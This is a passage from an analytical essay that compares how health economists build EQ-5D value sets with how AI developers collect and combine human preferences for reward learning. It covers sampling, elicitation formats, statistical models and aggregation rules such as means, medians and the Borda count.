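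Recruitment was still too slow, so halfway through, the researchers added people from a market research company's panel, excluding anyone who had taken part in a health survey in the previous six months. They completed 1,052 interviews in total. Even if all the interviewees had come from the register, fewer than a quarter of the people invited would have taken part.

Jensen and colleagues describe the final sample of 1,014 as representative, with a slight shortage of young and less educated people, but the shortage seems more than slight. People aged 18 to 24 made up 3.9% of the sample and 11.4% of the adult population. For people with only a secondary school education, the figures were 8.1% and 25.9%. An analyst could correct the educational imbalance by counting each of the 82 least educated respondents about three times, but this would work only if they had the same preferences as similarly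 educated people who did not take part.

For *Estimating the EQ-5D-5L value set for the Philippines*, Miguel, Rivera and colleagues (2022) interviewed only healthy, literate adults who did not live in institutions. A screener asked people whether they felt unwell or had any illnesses or disabilities, and the researchers excluded those with a disability or an acute illness. People with chronic conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure still counted as healthy and made up 26.6% of the sample.

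Within those limits, the quotas were more detailed than the UK's. They covered age, sex, region, urban or rural residence, education, income and the six largest ethnolinguistic groups. Interviewers worked in one rural and one urban town in each of the 17 regions. About a third of respondents did the interview in a language that the survey software did not offer. Only 48 of the 1,107 people approached refused, although local health workers had already chosen whom to invite.

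The sample matched the population almost exactly on age, sex and language group, but poor households made up 22.6% of it, against 33.9% nationally. There was no quota for religion, and Muslims made up 2.1% of the sample but 5.6% of the population. The exclusions are a more basic problem than either shortfall, because they gave people with disabilities no say in the survey. A Filipino who uses a wheelchair could not help decide how much being unable to walk should count, even though the values will help decide which treatments for it the government covers. Whether people with an illness should have more say than others in valuing it is a separate moral question.

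### Who is missing

All of these surveys were limited to adults. In the UK, analysts have long applied the adult values from the 1990s to the children's version of the questionnaire, the EQ-5D-Y. OHE reports that research has found this inappropriate. A separate UK value set for children's health is forthcoming, and OHE's researchers have been examining whether adolescents' preferences differ from adults'.

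Surveys also often miss people in institutions. For the 2018 value set for England, researchers chose addresses at random from residential postcodes and excluded communal establishments, according to *Assessing the health of the general population in England*. Such a rule leaves out places such as care homes, where many residents live in the severe states that the survey asks about. The 2023 survey was open to adults throughout the UK, but a care home resident would have had to hear about it and manage a video call or a trip to a central venue.

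Interviewers in the 2023 survey were also to stop if a participant became distressed or could not follow the task, and the analysts would exclude that interview. This is the right way to treat the participant, who still received the £50, but it means the average omits people who found the questions unbearable, perhaps because they or someone close to them had lived in one of these health states.

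Refusal remains the hardest gap to assess. Just under half of the sampled addresses took part in the survey for England's 2018 value set, and critics can at least use that figure to judge how much refusal might matter. The newer UK survey has no such figure, so readers can check the sample's age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation against the census but can't tell how unusual its members were in other respects.

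### Who supplies preferences to AI developers

Early RLHF relied on hired labour, and developers did not try to represent a population. For example, OpenAI used roughly 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, its model from early 2022. Nearly all of them spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine outputs, following OpenAI's written instructions. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts, or some 800 per contractor.

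For most of these prompts, OpenAI paid for only one person's ranking. When several contractors judged the same outputs, they agreed about 73% of the time. To test whether the model had simply learned these contractors' tastes, Ouyang and colleagues asked new contractors who had supplied no training data to judge its outputs. The new group preferred the model's outputs about as often as the original group did, which is good evidence that the model hadn't overfitted to a few individuals. But OpenAI hired both groups through the same companies, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public.

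The contractors' effect on the product was direct, because OpenAI made the model trained on their rankings the default for its paying customers.

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked the public for principles instead of rankings. For their experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, they recruited about 1,000 American adults through a survey company, aiming to match the country on age, sex, income and region. They also screened for some familiarity with AI, so their sample, like the Philippine one, represented a narrower group than the general public.

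Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those that the main opinion groups agreed on, and reworded them as principles a model could learn from. Because this process excludes statements that divide the groups, a sample can include people on both sides of a dispute without the final document reflecting either side.

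Anthropic trained one research model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. Neither became a product, but in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

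Kirk and colleagues (2024) built the PRISM dataset to record who holds which preferences. It contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The participants were born in 75 countries and included samples from the UK and the US that roughly matched each country's census. Each person described their background and what they wanted from an AI system, then held up to six conversations and rated the competing answers on a sliding scale. Some conversations were on a topic of the person's choice, and others were about values or controversial subjects.

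Because PRISM links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, other researchers can reweight the sample or study one group separately, which outsiders could not do with the InstructGPT rankings. Kirk and colleagues used the data to simulate what would happen if different samples of people chose a model for everyone, and found that the choice of sample affected how well the winning model suited other groups. But participants had to be fluent in English and registered with an online platform, so those from most of the 75 countries are unlikely to be typical of their compatriots. PRISM is a public resource and was not part of any one developer's training process, so its effect on deployed models is hard to trace.

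### OpenAI's survey and its successor

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The Model Spec is the company's public document on how its models should behave. The full survey followed in August 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 people around the world gave their views, which largely agreed with the Model Spec, and that the company changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

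Participants ranked possible answers to prompts on subjects where people's values differ. OpenAI generated the prompts from realistic situations, choosing parts of the Model Spec that people could reasonably dispute, such as the instruction to uphold fairness. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, reports 80% agreement, participants originally from more than 50 countries, and revised guidelines on political content.

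A thousand people from 50 countries is an average of 20 per country, fewer than the UK survey's allotment for Northern Ireland. A sample like that can reveal objections that the company's own staff missed, and it appears to have done so. But 20 people are too few to establish what people in a country want. If most of the sample came from a few countries, it might be enough to establish that for those countries, but it would include too few people from the rest.

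The survey also affected the models less directly than the InstructGPT contractors did. OpenAI compared the public's views with a document it had already written, decided which disagreements called for a change, and would then have to train its models to follow the new wording. Health researchers, by contrast, calculate the numbers in a value set from the public's answers.

In January 2026 OpenAI published a follow-up called CoVal, which asked people about the reasons behind their preferences. Participants rated criteria for answers to the earlier prompts. The company explains that a positive rating means "do this", a negative one means "avoid this", and a number from 0 to 10 shows how much the person cares. As with other rating scales, one person's 8 may not mean the same as another's.

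People could also write their own criteria, but the other participants never saw them, so each has a rating only from its author. On Polis, by contrast, participants voted on one another's statements, so one person's unusual idea could be widely supported or widely rejected. OpenAI used the CoVal ratings to compare models in its GPT-5 family, so the public's input served as a test of existing models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company was investing in.

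### Representativeness and time per person

Among these AI exercises, Collective Constitutional AI has the sample most like the UK valuation study's, with about 1,000 adults from one country, matched to that country's population on several characteristics. None of the AI exercises drew people at random from a population register, as the Belgian and Danish researchers did. The InstructGPT contractors were the least representative group and had the most direct influence on a product. Developers' later surveys reached a much wider public, but the developers decided how much of the results to use.

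The health surveys also spent more time on each person's answers. A Danish interview lasted between one and a half and two hours, including some extra questions for other research. A trained interviewer explained the task, watched for confusion and let people practise before any answer counted. In the UK, participants on video had to keep their cameras on so that the interviewer could see whether they were following. The automatic checks were less demanding, since the software flagged an interview if the ten valuations took less than five minutes. Someone could therefore average 30 seconds on each decision about how many years of life to give up without being flagged.

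On Polis, people voted alone by clicking agree, disagree or pass. That may be enough for a statement such as "the AI should tell the truth", which most people can judge quickly. It is less suitable for a conflict between principles, where people may not know what they think until someone has talked them through a case. PRISM took more effort, since participants had to hold a conversation before rating it, but they also had no interviewer.

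Surveys with similar numbers of respondents can differ in precision because some cover many more questions than others. The UK survey collected 12,000 valuations, before exclusions, to estimate the effects of 20 kinds of health problem, or about 600 valuations for each. OpenAI's survey had about as many respondents as the UK survey, but it covered disputes about fairness, political balance and many other subjects, using answers to prompts that could have been written in countless other ways. A developer who wanted comparable precision would have to survey far more people or choose a much smaller set of questions.

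Interviewing participants would be harder to scale than paying them. Paying the 1,200 people in the UK survey £50 each cost £60,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. The UK team planned for about 13 trained interviewers to conduct roughly 100 interviews each, and the interviews alone took nine months. A developer could afford to repeat that in many countries, but it would need to start long before the model was due for release.

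## Experiments comparing ways of asking

Even a representative sample can give a health state different values depending on how the interviewer asks. Economists have tested this by having people value the same states with more than one method. Some of the differences are large enough to change which treatments look cost-effective.

### Standard gamble against time trade-off

In the experiment with 97 students described earlier, Lipman and colleagues had each student value three health states with both the standard gamble and the time trade-off (TTO). The standard gamble gave higher values for all three, and the gap was widest for the worst state. The last two columns show how much of the gap remained after the researchers corrected both methods for the students' attitudes to loss, probability and time, using two ways of estimating those attitudes.

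| State | Standard gamble | TTO | Gap | Gap, corrected from each student's measured answers | Gap, corrected with standard curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21211 | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.085 | 0.014 | 0.102 |
| 31221 | 0.706 | 0.605 | 0.101 | 0.014 | 0.109 |
| 32341 | 0.518 | 0.390 | 0.128 | 0.039 | 0.092 |

Economists used to explain the gap between time trade-off (TTO) and standard gamble values by time preference, which lowers TTO values for states better than dead but does not affect the standard gamble. Bleichrodt (2002) argued in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities* that this explanation is incomplete because people also violate expected utility theory. Their dislike of losses raises the values from both tasks, while their misjudgement of probabilities affects only the gamble. Apparent risk aversion in the standard gamble would then be a mixture of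 loss aversion and misjudged probabilities.

Bleichrodt's explanation is plausible, but the students' answers only partly support it. For the state 21211, correcting for loss aversion alone lowered the TTO value from 0.665 to 0.537 and the standard gamble value from 0.750 to 0.630. With all the corrections, the gap between the two methods nearly vanished when the researchers worked directly from each student's answers, but it stayed at about 0.1 when they fitted standard curves to the same answers.

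In *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022) also interviewed 150 Dutch adults, showed them the value each of their answers implied, explained how health agencies use such values, and let them change it. People left many values alone but lowered about twice as many as they raised, which suggests that TTO values are somewhat too high. Their changes were small, moving the average for the worst state, 55555, from −0.68 to −0.72. Correcting for discounting and loss aversion moved it to −0.94 or −3.41, depending on what the researchers assumed people took as their starting point. The correction therefore seems to be in the right direction but too large.

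Loss aversion accounted for the whole average correction in this sample. Time preference made little difference on average because 37% gave later years less weight and 49% gave them more. In the British study by Lang and colleagues, more than 80% gave later years less weight. A correction for time preference measured in one sample may therefore be badly wrong for another.

### Rating scales, choices and the time trade-off

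Visual analogue scales do not give consistently higher or lower values than the TTO. In the UK's value sets, the scale gives lower values than the TTO for mild states and higher values for severe ones, while in Sweden the TTO values are higher throughout. Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2010), in *Health Utility Bias*, pooled earlier studies and found no support for the common view that rating scales give lower values. They suggested that the biases in the TTO may largely cancel out.

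Wang, Zhuo and colleagues (2020), in *Similar responses to EQ-5D-3L by two elicitation methods*, tried to make the rating scale and TTO agree. They had 313 Chinese medical students value 17 imperfect health states on a rating scale and, 72 hours later, by TTO. The average values mostly differed by less than 0.1, although the state 13212 averaged 0.62 on the rating scale and 0.49 by TTO. Wang and colleagues concluded that the two methods could be intrinsically equivalent and that the simpler rating scale suits the general population better.

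That goes well beyond their evidence. The software showed students how many of their answers were inconsistent and how widely their values varied, then invited them to revise. One of its quality targets for both methods was a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.3, and steering answers towards the same spread makes the two sets look more alike. The researchers also excluded 26 students for too many inconsistencies, and members of the public would presumably be inconsistent more often.

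Without that kind of help, people tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale. In *Head-to-head comparison of health-state values derived by a probabilistic choice model*, Krabbe, Stolk and colleagues (2016) asked 1,775 people in four countries to choose between two health states and then rate both. The average ratings of the 400 states all fell roughly between 40 and 70 on the scale. The values inferred from choices had a correlation of 0.93 with the ratings, but the relationship was curved. A correlation this high shows that the methods put the states in nearly the same order, but it is weak evidence that they agree on the distances between states, which a QALY calculation depends on.

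The same caution applies to choices and the TTO. Krabbe and colleagues cite correlations of 0.79 to 0.86 between the two. *A Program of Methodological Research* (Oppe, Devlin and colleagues, 2014) reports that in an early Dutch pilot, a discrete choice experiment (DCE) produced values that followed the same pattern as TTO values but were consistently slightly higher. When researchers added length of life to the choices, some early results came out low instead. In *Overview, Update, and Lessons Learned From the International EQ-5D-5L Valuation Work*, Stolk, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) suspect that the anchor is partly responsible. A TTO interviewer asks directly about states worse than dead, whereas the DCE model must extrapolate from the durations people saw down to zero. If people don't value time in proportion to its length, the extrapolation magnifies the error.

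People may also think differently in the two tasks. Robinson, Spencer and colleagues point out that people choose between options in a DCE, while the TTO is generally considered a matching task, in which they look for the number that makes two options equal. Researchers usually model DCE answers by assuming that people multiply the quality of a state by its duration, which *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks* (2026) describes as a contested assumption.

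Different versions of the same method can also give different values. Versteegh, Attema and colleagues (2013), in *Time to tweak the TTO*, compared several versions of the time trade-off (TTO) online. Placing the extra healthy years after the illness gave lower values than placing them before it, and the length of the illness affected which dimensions of health mattered most.

### How EuroQol rebuilt its interview

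EuroQol began testing ways to value the EQ-5D-5L in 2010. Its main pilot covered 1,600 people in Canada, England, the Netherlands and the United States, and used lead-time TTO for every state. The results were poor. Just six values accounted for 59% of the answers, and many people valued mild states the same as being dead or severe states the same as full health.

The setting seemed to affect how people answered. In England, interviewers saw people one at a time, while in the other three countries they supervised groups of 10 to 15. The six favourite values made up 45% of answers in England and 63% in the other countries, and people stopped after one or two questions in 8% of cases in England and 26% elsewhere. This comparison can't separate the effect of the setting from that of the country, but a later Dutch trial with 5,000 people online also suggested that the setting matters. In that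 trial, 46% stopped after one or two questions, compared with 22% in the main pilot.

Oppe and colleagues concluded that neither groups nor online surveys were suitable for the TTO. EuroQol adopted personal interviews and the composite TTO. In the Rotterdam trial described earlier, nobody gave the mild state 12112 a negative value any more, and the cluster of people valuing it at zero disappeared. Personal interviews and the composite TTO became the basis of version 1.0 of the protocol, which researchers in Canada, China, England, the Netherlands and Spain used in 2012 and 2013.

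Problems soon reappeared. About 20% of people valued some other state below 55555, the worst possible state. Mild states had suspiciously low values, and few answers fell below zero. EuroQol could investigate because its software had recorded the timing of every click. Some interviewers had rushed, and others had consistently skipped the explanation of states worse than dead, so their respondents never gave a negative value.

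The order of the questions biased the answers of respondents who hurried. The software starts with ten healthy years, then moves to zero and five, and respondents must answer several more questions to reach a value such as 0.9. Someone who wants to finish quickly will therefore stop at a value that is too low for a mild state. A larger sample would not have reduced this bias, because all respondents faced the same sequence.

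Version 1.1 added three practice states, a step for confirming each answer, and checks during fieldwork. The software flagged an interview if the interviewer skipped the worse-than-dead explanation, spent less than three minutes on the wheelchair example, or finished all ten valuations in under five minutes. It also flagged an interview if the respondent valued 55555 at least 0.5 above their lowest-valued state. If 40% or more of an interviewer's first ten interviews were flagged, the team excluded those ten and retrained the interviewer. After another ten interviews, the team could dismiss the interviewer and remove the data.

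According to Stolk and colleagues, studies that followed these rules had far fewer inconsistencies, less clustering and smaller differences between interviewers. This compares later studies with earlier ones, so other changes may have contributed. EuroQol tested its next ideas more rigorously, with teams in eight places assigning some people to version 1.1 and others to a modified task. Asking people to rank the states first, changing the sequence of questions, relabelling full health and separating the two halves of the task all had limited effects.

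A feedback step did better and became the main addition in version 2.0. It is the review at the end of the UK interview, in which people can flag their own answers. One in three people reconsidered at least one answer. Inconsistencies fell, but part of that fall is automatic because analysts can drop the flagged values.

Before version 2.1, interviewers were supposed to use the wheelchair example to demonstrate both halves of the task, but this was awkward and easy to forget. The software now brings up the second practice state described earlier, so that every respondent sees both halves. This probably prevents some misunderstanding, but it might also lead respondents to think that negative answers are expected, and the interview provides no way to separate the two effects.

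### Taking the interviewer away

In *Comparison of online and face-to-face valuation of the EQ-5D-5L* (2020), Jiang, Shaw and colleagues tested whether software could replace the interviewer. They used version 2.0 with 1,134 Americans in person and gave an online copy to 501 members of survey panels. The copy had the same states and practice tasks, a compulsory tutorial, an automated voice that read each state aloud, and a warning for anyone who answered in under 15 seconds. It left out the feedback step, which was too hard to explain without an interviewer.

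Online, 41.3% of people did not give the lowest value to 55555, the worst health state, compared with 12.2% face to face. The face-to-face figure fell to 3.1% after the researchers removed answers that respondents had flagged and people who had not understood the task. The modelled values ran from 1 down to 0.400 online and down to −0.307 face to face. Curing someone in the worst state would therefore gain 1.307 QALYs a year under the face-to-face values, more than twice the 0.600 gained under the online values. Anxiety or depression was the second most important dimension of health face to face and the least important online.

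Several details suggest that the online respondents were confused, though they might simply have had different preferences. In both groups, just under a quarter of the tasks reached the questions about states worse than dead, yet 22.7% of face-to-face answers were negative, compared with only 2.8% of online ones. On average, the online values differed by only about 0.03 from those of the 72 face-to-face respondents who, in the interviewers' judgment, did not understand the task. Haste can't be the whole explanation, because the median time per task was about 47 seconds online and 50 in person.

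Jiang and colleagues could not separate the effect of having no interviewer from the effect of recruiting through panels. Video interviews help here because they keep the interviewer but are held remotely. Lipman and colleagues had completed 36 in-person interviews for the Dutch study of loss aversion when the pandemic interrupted it, and they moved the remaining 114 to Zoom. They found no difference in the values or data quality, and the UK pilot found no effect of video either, so having an interviewer probably matters more than meeting in person.

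### Ratings and rankings of AI outputs

AI developers can also choose between formats, asking a labeller either to score each output or to say which of two is better. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on the same pairs of answers, from people and from a language model. The preferences implied by scores from 1 to 7 disagreed with the direct choices about 60% of the time for both kinds of labeller. Ties probably account for part of this, since a labeller can give two answers a 5 and still prefer one. The format also seemed to change what people paid attention to. They gave denser answers higher scores, but favoured accuracy when they compared two answers directly.

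The disagreement carried over to the finished systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, then used each to select answers. The system based on choices did better when evaluators compared the selected answers with a reference answer, but not when they scored the answers one at a time. A developer who trains and tests with the same format could therefore mistake a good match to the format for a better model. The experiment used a small model from 2023, so the 60% figure may not hold for current models, but the problem with testing doesn't depend on the model's size.

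Later work does not clearly favor either format. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), from Nvidia, added direct choices to a dataset that already had human scores for the same answers. On this matched data, reward models trained on scores performed about as well as those trained on choices. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, discussed earlier, did find an advantage in asking how strong a preference is.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi et al., 2025) found that superficial features sway a language model judge more when it chooses between two answers than when it scores each one. Adding features the judge liked, such as a more assertive tone, reversed about 35% of its pairwise preferences but only 9% of the preferences implied by its scores. This matters for training because many developers now use models as judges, though the result may not apply to human labellers.

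*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2025) is closer to EuroQol's programme, because it tests ways to improve the answers within one format. RLHF algorithms assume that people choose in a particular way. The experiments showed people the quantities they were assumed to be using, trained them to choose that way, or reworded the question. All three brought people's choices closer to the assumption. This makes the data easier to interpret, but it helps the labeller only if the prescribed way of choosing still expresses what they want.

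EuroQol's checks look easier to adopt than its personal interviews. A developer could record how long labellers take and include some pairs with an obvious answer, such as a correct reply beside a copy with an error inserted. Such pairs would serve the same purpose as 55555, the worst health state, in a health survey. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT contractors partly by how closely their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers. This screens out careless people, but also careful people who disagree with the company.

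### What to do when methods disagree

The simplest response is to choose one method and use it everywhere. EuroQol kept the TTO as its main method partly for continuity with older value sets. Using one method makes results comparable, but its bias can still affect decisions. Suppose a treatment restores people in state 32341 to full health and costs £12,200 a year. It costs £20,000 per QALY with the students' TTO value of 0.390, and about £25,300 with their standard gamble value of 0.518. A drug that keeps people alive in that state would look more cost-effective under the standard gamble. The choice of method therefore favours some patients over others. Balázs and Brodszky note that even small differences can influence a funding decision when the cost per QALY is close to the limit.

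Combining methods uses more of the data. Spain and England fitted one model to TTO answers and choices together, while the Netherlands, Canada, China, South Korea and Uruguay used only the TTO. Stolk and colleagues say that such decisions often depended on local matters, including a lack of software. They defend combining the methods on the assumption that both capture important aspects of the same preferences, though imperfectly. Pooling reduces random errors, but if one method is systematically wrong, pooling carries its error into the combined values. Averaging the two American values for 55555 would give about 0.05, which is hard to defend as anyone's considered opinion.

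In AI, the Nvidia researchers got their best reward model by training on scores first and then on choices. It reached 94.1% on a standard benchmark. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz et al., 2025) also reported good results with several kinds of feedback, but the feedback was simulated in tasks with a known reward. Real labellers may not have a single preference underlying their answers in every format.

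A third option is to report the results of each method separately. This takes little extra work once the data exist, and it shows which decisions depend on the method. Someone must still decide which results to use, because a health agency has to reach a yes-or-no decision and a training run needs a reward. But a developer could train one reward model on scores and another on choices, find the prompts where they favour different answers, and question people further about those prompts before training the final system. None of these studies tested that procedure, but it seems a better use of a second format than averaging the two sets of results.

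The reported range should include only methods that people can carry out properly. Adding Jiang's online survey to the face-to-face one would widen the range for 55555 so that it ran from −0.307 to 0.400, and people who had not understood the question would probably account for most of that width.

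## Models and theorems for combining answers

A valuation survey gives researchers thousands of conflicting answers about a small share of the possible health states. They then use a statistical model to estimate values for the remaining states and reduce everyone's answers to one number per state, much as a reward model does for AI outputs. In both fields, the choice of formula affects whose opinion prevails when people disagree.

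### From a hundred states to 3,125 values

As in the choice model described earlier, analysts usually estimate 20 amounts, or decrements (five dimensions with four steps each). They subtract these from 1, the value of full health, so the value of a state is

1 − (mobility + self-care + usual activities + pain + anxiety)

where each word stands for the decrement at that state's level of severity. The survey can leave out most states as long as it covers each level of each dimension in enough combinations. For the new UK survey, Rowen and colleagues used the 86 states in EuroQol's international protocol and added 16 more to improve the predictions.

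Adding up decrements means that severe pain lowers the value by the same amount whether or not the person is also severely depressed. To let every pair of problems interact, analysts would need another 160 numbers (16 combinations of levels for each of ten pairs of dimensions). The UK team decided against this because people would have had to value too many states, and because the team knew of no evidence that such interactions matter. That lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because most countries have used the standard 86 states, which suit an additive model, so the existing data are poorly suited to detecting interactions.

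Some models need even fewer numbers. Garratt, Stavem and colleagues (2024), in *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway*, estimated one weight for each dimension and one fraction for each level between none and extreme. On every dimension, a slight problem counts for 15.2% of an extreme one, a moderate problem for 31.7% and a severe problem for 77.5%. The state 15432 has no mobility problems, extreme self-care problems, severe problems with usual activities, moderate pain and slight anxiety, so its value is

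1 − (0 + 0.206 + 0.775 × 0.179 + 0.317 × 0.391 + 0.152 × 0.472) = 0.460

Eight numbers therefore produce all 3,125 values. This model predicted average TTO values slightly better than one with 20 separate decrements, but it assumes that "slight" is the same proportion of "extreme" for pain as for walking.

### Repeated answers, the floor and hybrid models

Each person values about ten states, and someone who hates giving up years of life will rate all ten highly. Analysts allow for this with random effects, which add a personal constant to each person's answers and assume the constants follow a normal curve. Without these constants, the model would treat ten answers from one person as answers from ten people. Random effects let people differ in how highly they rate states overall, but not in whether they think pain is worse than depression.

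The time trade-off's floor of −1 affects averages too. Suppose people's values for a health state follow a normal curve with an average of −0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 27% of people would value the state below −1, but the interviewer can only record −1, so the recorded average is −0.62. The Tobit model described earlier corrects for this by finding the normal curve that best fits all the answers, which in this example would bring the average back to −0.7. If the values do not follow a normal curve, the correction could be wrong, and there are no answers below the floor to check it against.

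A hybrid model fits one set of decrements to both the TTO values and the choices from a DCE. An added number, θ, converts differences in TTO value into the units of the logistic choice formula, and the software finds the decrements and θ that make both sets of answers most likely. The weight of each task depends on how many answers it supplies and how erratic they look, unless the analyst overrides it. For Norway, Garratt and colleagues combined 12,370 TTO values with 8,659 choices from the same 1,237 people. Adding the choices reduced the typical prediction error only from 0.0778 to 0.0764.

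### Who chooses the model

EuroQol's international protocol prescribes the questions but not the analysis. Rowen, Mukuria and McDool (2022), in *A systematic review of the methodologies and modelling approaches*, compared 29 studies covering 27 value sets. Ten sets used TTO answers alone and 17 came from hybrid models. Researchers first adopted hybrids partly to cope with poor TTO data. Only ten studies examined how the two kinds of answer were related, and in one of these the researchers decided against combining them. The UK steering group also chose TTO alone, after criticism of the hybrid model behind England's 2018 set.

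Among the 22 studies that reported a separate TTO analysis, the most common model was a Tobit with a floor at −1. Six added random effects, and five let answers vary more for some states than for others. None included interactions between dimensions or allowed for differences in how people weigh one problem against another.

Researchers mostly chose the final model by how well it fitted the data, how simple it was, and whether worse health always had a lower value. None of the studies reported involving policymakers, patients or the public in the choice, although some studies may have involved them without reporting it. Rowen and colleagues question whether researchers alone should make a choice that will guide public spending. For the 2026 UK value set, the team used criteria it had fixed in advance and chose a Tobit model with random effects. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*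 reports in its summary that no single model could account for every feature of the data.

The Norwegian results show why statistical fit can't settle the choice of model. One version of the hybrid model subtracted a constant of 0.036 for any departure from full health, and another had no constant. Both had a prediction error of 0.0764. The state 11211 (slight problems with usual activities) has a value of 0.940 with the constant and 0.973 without it, so curing that problem would gain 0.060 QALYs a year under one version and 0.027 under the other. The researchers chose the version without the constant, which more than doubles the cost per QALY of such a cure. Values for the worst state barely differ, so choosing between the two models is in effect choosing how much mild illness should count.

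Excluding answers also affects whose opinions count. Of the 29 studies, 11 dropped values that respondents had flagged, eight dropped people whose values tended to rise as health got worse, and seven dropped people who gave every state the same value. Devlin, Shah and Buckingham (2017), in *What is the Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of ‘Average’ Preferences*, compare discarding unusable answers to discarding spoiled ballots. They point out that a person may refuse to give up any years of life because of a religious belief that life is precious. An answer that looks like a failure to engage with the task may therefore be the person's actual view.

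### Mean, median and majority

Almost all value sets estimate a mean. An invented example with three people shows how much this can matter.

| | Severe pain | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Person 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Person 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Pain has the worse mean, but depression has the worse median, and two of the three people rate depression as worse. Pain has the worse mean because Person 1's gap of 1.0 between the two states outweighs the other two people's gaps of 0.2 each. If Person 1 still thought pain was worse but used less of the scale, giving pain 0.3 and depression 0.6, the means would be 0.63 and 0.60, and depression would come out worse. Some people use more of the scale because they would suffer more, and others because they answer trade-off questions differently. The mean gives both kinds of people the same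 extra influence.

Real answers are often lopsided in this way. When 443 people in the UK valued the state 32442, the mean was 0.38, the median was 0.50 and the most common answer was 1.00. A treatment that cured this state for £12,400 a year would cost £20,000 per QALY by the mean and £24,800 by the median. Schneider (2021), in *Social tariffs and democratic choice*, found a larger gap between mean and median in the UK's 1990s data. For extreme pain with no other problems, the mean was 0.24 and the median 0.43, and 58% of people wanted a higher value than the mean.

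The mean uses the information about strength of preference that the TTO was designed to collect, and multiplying it by the number of people gives the total. These are advantages, but Devlin and colleagues found nothing in welfare economics that settles the choice. The usual case for adding up benefits concerns the people who receive them, whereas a value set applies the public's opinions to patients' health. Devlin and colleagues also cite a study using a different form of TTO in which a few people's values for very severe states approached minus infinity, which would make a mean meaningless. The floor at −1 prevents this by limiting each person's influence, and a Tobit correction partly removes the limit.

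Schneider argues that no health state has a true value, so people who give different answers are disagreeing rather than making errors that cancel out. Medians can also contradict a majority, although the median may look like the democratic solution. In Schneider's example, three people value one state at 0.65, 0.94 and 0.34, and another at 0.44, 0.83 and 0.98, respectively. Two of the three prefer the first state, but its median is lower, at 0.65 compared with 0.83.

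Schneider proposes letting people vote on treatments instead of averaging their values. Analysts would work out each treatment's cost per QALY from each person's own answers, and the health service would fund it if that cost was within a set limit for a majority. Suppose the three people in the table vote on a £10,000 treatment that replaces a year of severe pain with full health, and the limit is £20,000 per QALY. By the mean values, the treatment costs about £13,600 per QALY and passes. By individual values, it costs about £5,600 per QALY for Person 1 and £50,000 for each of the others, so it fails by two votes to one. Everyone's vote has equal weight, but how bad Person 1 thinks the pain is has no effect on the result beyond that one vote. Schneider acknowledges this drawback. The method would also need far more detailed data than a value set does.

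### Standard reward learning as a Borda count

AI developers who collect only choices between outputs have no values to average, so their method works more like voting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the loss function, which measures how badly a model fits its training data, as an implicit rule for combining people's preferences. For standard reward learning, the rule is close to one Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the 18th century. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

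Halpern and colleagues state the result for a single prompt, assuming the developer knows exactly what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer and can give every answer any score. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores then rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, which is its Borda score. A higher Bradley–Terry score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same set of answers, so the two orders must match.

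Suppose A and B are different answers, and C is a slightly worse rewording of B. Of 100 people, 55 rank them A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. Each row shows how often an answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers A to either alternative, yet B gets the highest reward. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.53 above A, which predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. Someone could defend this result because nobody ranks B last, while 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and mention the classic complaint that it rewards blandness.

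The effect of C is harder to defend. Without it, A would win by 55 to 45. Language models tend to produce the same answer in many wordings, so near-duplicates are common in AI training, and the reward can depend on which wordings the developer happened to sample. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer then has to decide what counts as close.

Cleaning the data can also change the winner. Many developers collect several judgements of each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda rule with one that counts how many head-to-head comparisons each answer wins. A wins both of its comparisons, so it would now get the highest reward.

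### What a single reward cannot represent

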